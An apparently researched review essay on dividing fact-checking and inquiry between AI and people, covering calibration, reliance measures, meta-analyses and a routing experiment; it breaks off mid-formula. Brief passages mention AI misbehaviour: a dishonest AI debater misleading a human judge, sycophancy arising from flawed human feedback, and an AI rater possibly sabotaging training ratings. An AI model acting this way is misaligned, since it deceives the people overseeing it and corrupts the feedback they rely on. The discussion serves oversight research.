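# Dividing Fact-Checking and Inquiry Between AI and People: What the Evidence Shows

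## How an inquiry can be divided between AI and people

Fact-checking, intelligence analysis and reviewing research are all forms of inquiry, in which someone asks whether a claim is true, looks for evidence, reasons from it and settles on an answer. Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves, using search engines to find documents. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, can now attempt every part of the job. So a newsroom that checks politicians' statements, or a company that wants to know whether its chatbot tells the truth, has to decide which parts to give to AI and which to people. One popular approach is to have AI do the searching and reasoning and leave the judgment to people. Whether this works well depends on how accurate AI and people are at each part, which experiments can measure.

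### The steps of an inquiry

For the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and compared it with human raters. One example in the study uses the statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

Someone first has to pick out the statement as worth checking. The AI then splits it into parts that evidence can settle: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant portion of a person's daily need. It searches the web for each part and selects a few verbatim quotations from the results. One gives 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh fruit, while a US Department of Agriculture entry gives 58.8 mg. A health page puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg. From these quotations the AI judges each part and then the whole statement, which counts as accurate only if every part does. It rates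 this statement "accurate", with 95% confidence.

The last step is to decide whether that verdict is good enough to act on. It surely is for a pub quiz, but someone writing diet sheets for a hospital might want to know why the AI's reasoning used the 58.8 mg figure rather than the 5 to 50 mg range. 100 g of strawberries supplies about one and a half times the daily need at 58.8 mg, but only an eighth of it at 5 mg. The verdict probably still holds, since most of the range would supply a decent share of the daily need. But the AI had already made a judgment when it chose the figure, well before the step called judgment.

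Research on automated fact-checking divides the work in much the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, lists four tasks: detecting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict (typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information") and producing a justification. Only some systems produce a justification, and because it comes after the verdict, the reasons a reader sees may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), compared the automated pipeline with a fuller account of the fact-checking process. It found that the stages that make the process trustworthy are either missing from the automated version or present with no stated standard of correctness. The automated version largely lacks claim construction, near the start of the process, where someone settles the question, and correction, near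 the end, where someone acts on the answer. *Althea* (2026) argues that the designers of most systems treat people as consumers of verdicts and never model what happens to users' own judgment afterward.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Once a person sees any of the AI's work, they can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is when the AI is wrong about the strawberries and a person who would have got it right alone goes along with it. Under-reliance is when the AI is right but the person overrules or discounts it and does worse as a result.

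Over-reliance is hard to measure because a person who gives a wrong answer when the AI is also wrong might have been wrong anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore count it only where raters with the AI's help do worse than raters without it. Under-reliance can do just as much harm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and saw no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's reading and their own as if they were statistically independent.

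People could more easily decide how much to trust an answer if it came with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. This estimate, a number from 0 to 1, is the answer's confidence. The strawberry checker runs 50 times on the same sentence, a program discards the badly formatted runs, and the confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agree with the majority. A confidence of 95% in the verdict "accurate" means that about 19 in 20 usable runs reached that verdict.

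An AI can agree with itself and still be wrong, so somebody has to test its confidence score against the facts. The score is calibrated if answers given at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Calibration is necessary here but not enough, because a checker that is right 88% of the time and reports 0.88 for every claim is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't be used to pick out which claims need a second look.

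The aim of combining people and AI is complementarity, which means that the team is more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if people are right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and if the way the work is divided lets the team use those correct judgments.

### Four proposed divisions

Four ways of dividing an inquiry between AI and people recur in the literature. Each depends on an empirical claim, which the last column of the table states in testable form.

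| Division | The AI's part | People's part | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gathers, people judge | Finds, selects and summarises evidence | Weigh the evidence and reach the verdict | People judge the gathered evidence better than the AI would, and its selection does not mislead them |
| AI decides the easy cases, people the hard ones | Gives the final verdict where its confidence is high | Give the verdict on the rest | The AI's confidence picks out its likely errors, and people beat it on those cases |
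| AI argues, people judge | Makes the case for each side | Pick the winner | A lie is harder to defend than to expose, and the judge can follow the exposure |
| AI drafts, people approve | Writes the finished answer | Accept or reject it | People notice bad drafts and have time to look |

Having AI gather information and people judge it has the widest appeal. The publishing executive Ashutosh Ghildiyal defended this division in an August 2026 opinion piece in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Ghildiyal assigns "mechanical cognition", such as retrieving, comparing and summarising, to AI, and discovery and discernment to people. Shin, in *Epistemic Labor and Human–AI Collaboration in Fact-Checking*, divides fact-checking similarly, with AI making it faster and broader while people supply context, ethical oversight and public trust.

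When readers questioned this in the comments, Ghildiyal said that non-mechanical cognition meant consciousness, and that consciousness exists independently of matter. The readers replied that human thought arises from physical processes in networks of neurons, and one saw no fundamental reason why artificial networks could not do the same. No fact-checking experiment will settle that dispute, but a designer only needs to know whose verdicts are more accurate. Ghildiyal's own worry is more useful in practice. An editor who reads an AI summary of the reviewers' reports before the reports themselves has let the AI decide what looks important. This is the 58.8 mg problem again, and it means that the line between gathering and judging is much less clear than the proposal requires.

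Splitting the work by case avoids that line because whoever gets a case does all of it. Jain and colleagues accept the AI's verdict above a threshold and have people rate the sentence at or below it. They preferred a threshold of 0.62, so no person would have reviewed the strawberry example. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the same idea as releasing as many AI answers as possible while keeping their error rate under control, and escalating the rest to experts.

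In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) give a clear rule for when to automate a case. Suppose a calibrated AI assigns a probability *x* to a statement being true. Its chance of classifying the statement correctly is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Their rule is to automate the case if that chance exceeds the accuracy people reach when they see *x*.

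The case for keeping people involved is that they make different mistakes from the AI or have information it lacks, as a radiologist may about a patient. How much they can add varies by task. Across the tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even a system that always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it could therefore be at most 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

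The idea that AI should argue and people should judge comes from AI safety research. In *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AIs receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss.

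"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs arguing before a human judge about where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or survey every argument for every destination, because each AI has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching them play, without being able to evaluate individual moves.

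Irving and colleagues support their debate proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. In the analogy, an algorithm that can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of work takes the place of the judge. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. With a proposed solution to check, it can solve those in NP. As referee of a debate between perfect players, it can solve those in PSPACE, a class that contains both P and NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger. They stress that this is only an analogy. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

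Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), discusses two reasons to doubt debate. A dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent cannot efficiently show the judge where the flaw is. Debate may also help only judges above some minimum level of ability, and it is unclear whether human judges reach that level.

In an arrangement most people know from office work, one person drafts and another approves. Its best-known public form is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate short corrections to posts. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, while only people decide which ones appear. X now works this way, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026)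 describes. Li, De and colleagues gave speed, trust and legitimacy as their reasons. The last two are not claims about accuracy, since readers might accept a note because a varied group of people chose it, even if an AI would have chosen better. Evidence about error rates therefore bears on only part of this proposal.

### Whether judgment belongs to people

Some philosophers and scientists think inquiry should be divided according to what people and AI systems are, regardless of how well each currently scores. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for "a principled division of epistemic labour" (the work of coming to know things). On this view, a model's outputs are not knowledge because the model does not regulate its reasoning by reflecting on it, holds no position firmly enough to resist revision, and commits itself to nothing. The model may be excellent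 at spotting patterns and developing hypotheses, but reflective control, roughly the ability to question whether one's own reasoning deserves trust, remains with people. AI should therefore support inquiry without claiming authority.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares human and AI judgment at seven stages, from perception to values, and finds a gap at every one. The gap that matters most for fact-checking is that people can notice when they don't know something and withhold judgment, while a language model, according to the paper, must always produce an answer.

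The strawberry checker offers some support for this. It could have rated a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed" overall, but it never did so across 1,918 test sentences, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. But its confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, and a system that sends low-confidence sentences to people in effect withholds judgment. Jain and colleagues scored the human raters' "can't confidently assess" answers as wrong, so the raters got no credit for withholding judgment, their supposed advantage.

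Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry that a fluent answer makes people feel that they know something without having done the work of judging, and they consider this a harm even when the answer is true. They may be right, but this gives no reason to expect a person's verdict on the strawberries to be more accurate than the AI's. Not all philosophers reserve epistemic authority for people. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the view that an AI can be a source of it, and suggest that the same system may be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

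In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when a person should defer to AI. One answer is that the verdict of a reliably superior AI should replace the person's own reasons. The argument is that if the AI is right more often than the person, mixing in the person's own hunches can only make the result less accurate.

Lange rejects this for three reasons. The AI may have missed something the user knows, but its track record encourages the user to assume that it missed nothing. It shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or visible incoherence, by which people catch a human expert going wrong. And a user who accepts an opaque verdict in place of their own reasons doesn't learn the reasons behind it.

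Lange's alternative treats the AI's output as a weighty reason among others. In practice the user defers by default, and holds back or reconsiders in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

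A dietitian who knows that the hospital's strawberries are tinned has a reason of the last kind. The rule also supports human oversight on grounds other than ethics or law, because someone has to notice when an exception applies.

This seems right as an ideal, but it requires people to weigh their own reasons well, and the track-record argument is strongest when they don't. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. An overconfident person can mistake a hunch for something the AI failed to consider. Lange also concedes that few current systems will easily meet the conditions for deserving deference.

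### Why AI developers need human verdicts

AI developers also depend on how well people judge claims, because they use human ratings to train models and to test finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they rate highly. If raters cannot tell a true sentence about strawberries from a plausible false one, training rewards plausibility. Jain and colleagues name misleading information and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as results of such unreliable feedback. Because rating answers for both training and testing gets harder as models improve, they study what they call amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI.

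Jain and colleagues give three reasons not to hand all the rating to AI, although doing so would be simpler. First, people may keep particular strengths even where AI is better overall. Second, an AI rater might one day be able to sabotage the ratings. Third, people are by definition the authority on what people want. The third reason is sound, but it applies only to questions about preferences, not to factual questions such as those about vitamin C.

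Even the answer key in such studies usually comes from people. In the DeepMind study, three trained raters labelled each test sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. A wrong score for the AI therefore means that at least two of the three raters disagreed with it.

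## How to measure whether a human-AI team works

A study can score people working alone, the AI working alone, and the team against reference answers, which are the answers it treats as correct. Many studies make the mistake of not scoring the AI alone, which can hide the fact that the team is less accurate than the AI. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people classified 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% when they saw an AI's predictions. The AI alone classified 73% correctly, so leaving people out would have produced more accurate answers.

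*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses this experiment and names the two comparisons. A team shows "human augmentation" if it beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy", the paper's term for complementarity, if it also beats the AI alone. Augmentation is a reasonable goal where law or ethics requires a person to decide. Elsewhere it is too low a standard, because a weak worker can usually improve by copying a stronger one.

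Most experiments still measure only augmentation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 effects from experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Only 171 came with a test of the AI alone.

### What people can add to the AI

A designer can't tell from the three accuracy figures alone whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same claims. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of measures for this, and an invented example shows how they work.

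Suppose a newsroom tests an AI on 1,000 claims, each either true or false, and the AI gets 870 right. People working alone get 680 of those 870 right, plus 70 of the 130 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 750. A second group, which sees the AI's answers before giving its own, gets 830 of the 870 and 35 of the 130 right, for a total of 865.

| Measure | What it counts | Unassisted people | Assisted people |
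|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | Person right | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| Opportunity | Person right, AI wrong | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Risk | Person wrong, AI right | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| Oracle accuracy | At least one of them right | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Correction rate | Person right, among the 130 AI-wrong claims | 53.8% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy on AI-correct claims | Person right, among the 870 AI-correct claims | 78.2% | 95.4% |

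Oracle accuracy is what an imaginary router would score if it always picked the right source. It is everything the AI gets right, plus the claims that only the person gets right:

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity

How much better is this than simply using the better of the two? The person's accuracy is the share of claims that both get right, plus the opportunity. The AI's accuracy is that same shared part, plus the risk. The oracle scores the shared part plus both, so it beats the AI by the opportunity and beats the person by the risk. The better source is the one it beats by less:

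oracle gain over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

Choosing between the unassisted group's answers and the AI's can add at most 7.0 percentage points, from 87.0% to 94.0%.

Real routers add less, because they also send people some claims that the AI had right. The number of claims the team gets right is the number the AI gets right alone, plus the opportunity claims the router gives to people, minus the risk claims it gives them. If the router hands over 50 of the 70 opportunity claims and 40 of the 190 risk claims, the team gets 880 right, 10 more than the AI alone. If it hands over 60 risk claims instead of 40, the team gets 860 right, 10 fewer than the AI alone.

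Human accuracy, the usual measure, is 11.5 points higher in the assisted group, but assisted people still score below the AI's 87.0%. They also correct half as many of the AI's errors as unassisted people do, and the highest accuracy routing could achieve falls from 94.0% to 90.5%.

With AI assistance, people's mistakes became more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues measure this with "excess joint error", the share of items that both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Unassisted people and the AI are both wrong on 60 claims, compared with about 33 if their errors were unrelated. With assistance, they are both wrong on 95, compared with about 18. Shi and colleagues saw the same drop in corrections with both kinds of assistance they tried.

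The assistance is still useful. It fixes 150 mistakes but loses 35 corrections, and it cuts the number of claims at risk from 190 to 40, which makes poor routing far less dangerous. A newsroom with no good way of choosing which claims to send to people might reasonably prefer the assisted group, while one with a good router would want people to answer unassisted.

### Whether people follow the right advice

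Comparing two groups gives only net changes. Some assisted people may have caught AI errors they would have missed alone, while others abandoned more than 35 right answers. To see people change their minds, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They drop the cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because it is then impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

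- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong. It is the share in which the person sticks with the right answer.

Suppose the newsroom's figures came from a study of this kind, and nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with. People would start with the wrong answer on 190 claims that the AI had right and switch to the AI's answer on 150 of them, so their relative AI reliance would be 79%. They would start with the right answer on 70 claims that the AI had wrong and keep it on 35 of them, so their relative self-reliance would be 50%.

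In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. People accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice, but they did not achieve complementarity.

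The two-step design may itself change what people do with the AI's advice, because it asks them for a first answer. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. A two-step experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how people would use a tool that shows both at once.

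Merging the two ratios into a single score for "appropriate reliance" loses the distinction they were designed to measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

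Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the more basic objection that this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. The assisted group in the newsroom makes 135 errors, and 95 of them match the AI's, so they seem to trust the AI too much. But they would have got 870 claims right instead of 865 by always following it, so they also seem to trust it too little.

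Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right cases. Under the same assumptions, people in the newsroom initially disagree with the AI on 260 claims and then follow it on 185 of them, or 71%. Someone who followed it equally often but chose perfectly would get 935 claims right, against the oracle's 940. The assisted group gets 75 fewer claims right than the oracle, 5 from following the AI at the wrong rate and 70 from following it on the wrong claims. These people need better signs of when the AI is wrong, because telling them to trust it more, or less, would barely help.

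An oracle is a harsh standard, though, because it already has the answers. Guo and colleagues use a fairer standard, a perfectly rational person who has only the information participants saw. If even that person could not have spotted the AI's errors, the display or the task is at fault, not the participants.

### How often teams have succeeded

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives the best-known base rate. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team. The analysis compares results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

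Teams beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. That average covers very different situations:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better source (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
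| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a fact-checker does when rating a claim "true" or "false". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and might be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

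Whether people or the AI do better alone matters more. The same researchers repeated the hotel-review experiment with bird photographs, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. This time people alone scored 81%, and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A statistical artefact may also lower the overall average, because each experiment compares the team with whichever scored higher, the people or the AI, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck.

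Fact-checking with a strong AI falls into both of the groups where human-AI teams did worst, since it is a decision task and the AI alone is usually better than a person alone. But in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, point out that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically. The poor record is therefore a reason to doubt the value of giving people AI advice, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of routing parts of the task to one or the other.

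Newer evidence suggests that teams still do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with that meta-analysis, reports results similar to its overall findings. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better source by 0.35. Removing 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

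AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data for AutoAnalysis. When a second AI system rechecked random samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small. A bigger limitation is that AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of them must have tested models well behind today's. AutoAnalysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This supports dividing the work, but the finding is exploratory and could reflect other features of those experiments.

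Results in medicine are similar. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using AI "did not universally outperform" the AI alone, but describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

Berger and colleagues challenge this pessimism because they think the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the team did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its credible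 interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. The idea is still worth testing, especially for fact-checking, because a person checking a politician's claim often never learns whether the verdict was right, whereas a radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result. If people need feedback to work well with AI, a fact-checking team will have to create it, perhaps by mixing in claims whose answers it already knows.

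### Ways to get the wrong result

Errors in the reference answers do the most damage on claims where the AI appears to be wrong, which are the ones people are supposed to correct. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of true-or-false claims, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong at random. Out of 1,000 claims, the AI will appear to be wrong on 140, but 45 of those will be errors in the reference answers. Nearly a third of the "corrections" people could make would therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one.

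Shi and colleagues required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, which would be far too loose for this AI, since half of its apparent errors could then be mistakes in the reference answers. They also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which helps because a larger share of the apparent errors is then real. One of their datasets asks which of two replies a person in a conversation preferred, but the raters didn't see earlier parts of the conversation that the person had seen. A rater may therefore give the "wrong" answer only because they had less information.

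Results also depend on who takes part. Many studies recruit paid online workers instead of the professionals who would do the job, which could overstate or understate how much AI would help those professionals. AutoAnalysis found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, while *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Experts may also outperform the AI working alone, which would put their team in the group with the best record.

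"A person alone" can also mean several people voting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, individuals were right 43.5% of the time, while the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially compared unassisted panels that had about seven answers per question, because of ratings left over from an earlier round, with assisted panels that had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the difference in size reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the team removed the old ratings. On another dataset, their software failed to read 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in unexpected formats. It failed to read only 0.08% of the answers in one assisted group, whose form restricted what people could type. This difference accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage.

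They fixed both problems, but their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned to each kind of assistance. They therefore treat the differences between conditions as observational, since people in one condition may have differed from the others to begin with.

An overall average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In the same study, one form of assistance changed accuracy by less than a point overall, but raised it by more than 30 points on one dataset and lowered it by 26 on another. The average would not help a newsroom that handles only one of those kinds of question.

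Studies of good AI systems also tend to include too few AI errors to measure correction rates precisely. With 130 AI-wrong claims, the unassisted correction rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A pilot with 100 claims would contain only about 13 AI errors, and the margin would be 27 points. Even with all 1,000 claims, the newsroom could not be confident that its assisted group was worse than the AI, because only the AI was right on 40 claims and only the assisted group was right on 35, a difference chance could easily produce. The halving of corrections is much too large to attribute to chance.

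One remedy is to include extra AI errors on purpose. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate but selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This gives better estimates of how people respond to bad advice, but researchers must reweight the results to the AI's real error rate before estimating the team's accuracy. People who see wrong answers half the time may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

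## Letting AI decide the cases it is sure of

In nearly all the experiments behind the poor record of human-AI teams, a person made the final decision on every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal and colleagues, compares that arrangement with one in which the AI makes the final decision on some cases. Both arrangements used the same people, the same AI and claims from the same database. The August 2026 version adds an estimate of what would change with a much stronger AI.

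### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

The rule for letting the AI decide a claim compares the AI's accuracy with people's at each probability *x* that the AI gives to the claim being true. The calibrated AI's accuracy is max(*x*, 1 − *x*), or 90% at *x* = 0.9 and 80% at *x* = 0.2.

V(*x*) is people's accuracy when they see the AI's confidence, *x*, and can use or ignore it. Researchers measure it by showing people the number and scoring their answers. If V(0.9) were 0.8, people would be right 80% of the time on claims where the AI alone would be right 90% of the time, so the designer should automate those claims. If V(0.5) is above 0.5, people do better than chance on claims where the AI doesn't, so those claims should go to people.

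A perfectly rational person would never score below the AI, because they could always copy it. So wherever V(*x*) drops below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), people are relying on the AI too little. Laziness, stubbornness and skill all affect V, but the designer can choose a policy from V alone, without knowing how much each contributes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call V a "sufficient statistic".

V also determines how much to tell people about the claims they judge. Suppose the AI gives half of these claims a 0.5 probability of being true and the other half 0.9. If the designer shows people the exact probabilities, average accuracy is halfway between V(0.5) and V(0.9). If the designer combines them into one message, that 70% of these claims are true, accuracy is V(0.7). If V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below it, the average is at least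 as high as V(0.7). Combining probabilities then never improves accuracy, so the best policy is to show people the AI's exact probabilities.

V need not be convex, because people might slack off so much when the AI looks precise that a vaguer message would serve them better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made more accurate decisions when given a less precise AI.

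All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on *x*. The message "70% likely" has to work equally well whether every claim behind it is at 0.7 or half are at 0.5 and half at 0.9. Its wording can't matter either. If the assumption holds, one experiment is enough to predict the accuracy of any policy, but otherwise the predictions will be wrong.

### The experiment

In Stage 1, which ran in July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each judged 30 claims. The claims came from FEVEROUS, a public database of statements that annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages and tables and other annotators labelled. After filtering, 41,969 claims remained, 65.4% of them true. Participants saw each claim with the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for their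 own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates. They spent an average of 47 seconds on each claim and then saw the right answer.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, without web access. The researchers gave it each claim with the words "True or False" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word. They sorted the claims into 200 bins by the resulting score, then replaced each claim's score with the share of claims in its bin that were true.

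People who saw the AI's probability for a claim were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, but they did well on different claims. When the AI's probability (*x*) was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were less accurate than the AI alone. V, people's accuracy as a function of *x*, was close to convex, so people should see the AI's exact probability on the claims in between.

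Stage 2 followed in September with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight claims under each of five policies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, had registered the policies in advance, so they couldn't change the policies to fit the results.

| Policy | How it works | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
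|---|---|---|---|
| Automation plus disclosure | AI decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people see *x* and decide the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, unassisted people | AI decides below 0.39 and above 0.68; people decide the rest, knowing only that 57% of those claims are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Stoplight | People decide everything and see one of three values: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
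| Disclosure, no automation | People decide everything and see *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People alone | People decide everything, knowing only that 65.4% of claims are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and assisted people by 2.6, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The policy therefore achieved complementarity, which assisted people did not achieve when they decided every claim. The gain was small, at about 16 more correct answers per 1,000 claims than the AI alone.

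Once the AI had taken the claims it was sure of, showing people its opinion on the others made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.2 points that could easily be zero. V is nearly flat between 0.40 and 0.67, so learning that the AI gives a claim a 45% or 60% chance of being true hardly changes how well people do. Leaving people unassisted also saved more time. Averaged over all claims, including those nobody had to look at, automation reduced human time per claim by 64% when people worked unassisted and by 55% when they saw the AI's opinion. A newsroom short of staff would probably choose to leave people unassisted.

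If a law or an editor requires people to decide every case, it is worth showing them the AI's probability estimate. Doing so raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a rough three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to combine people's own probabilities with the AI's. It reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from the simple cut-offs, so these people's judgments contained very little other useful information.

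The predictions were good but not perfect. People alone did 1.6 points better than V implied, probably because claims that are easy for the AI are easier for people too. Predicting accuracy at particular levels of the stoplight is a harder test. V predicted 73% at the lowest level and 79% at the highest, and participants scored 73% and 78%. The usual method in computer science, which treats people's unassisted accuracy on the same claims as fixed, would have predicted 61% and 74%. So the assumption behind V isn't exactly true, but it was close enough to choose the right policy here.

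### Why people did worse than the number in front of them

People may underuse good advice because they underrate the advice or because they overrate their own judgment. V alone can't distinguish these explanations, since both produce the same curve. But the probabilities participants gave suggest overconfidence. Of the claims they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. People who rarely looked anything up were the worst calibrated.

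To measure each cause, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with what they had found out themselves. They then calculated how accuracy would change if only one bias were removed. Removing the distrust of the AI would raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7. Making participants perfectly rational would raise it by 2.2.

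The radiology study that Agarwal and colleagues first released in 2023 reached the opposite diagnosis. Its 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. They judged their own evidence about right and gave the AI far too little weight. The two studies can be compared with a simple formula:

log-odds of the answer = *b* × log-odds from the AI + *c* × log-odds from the person's own evidence

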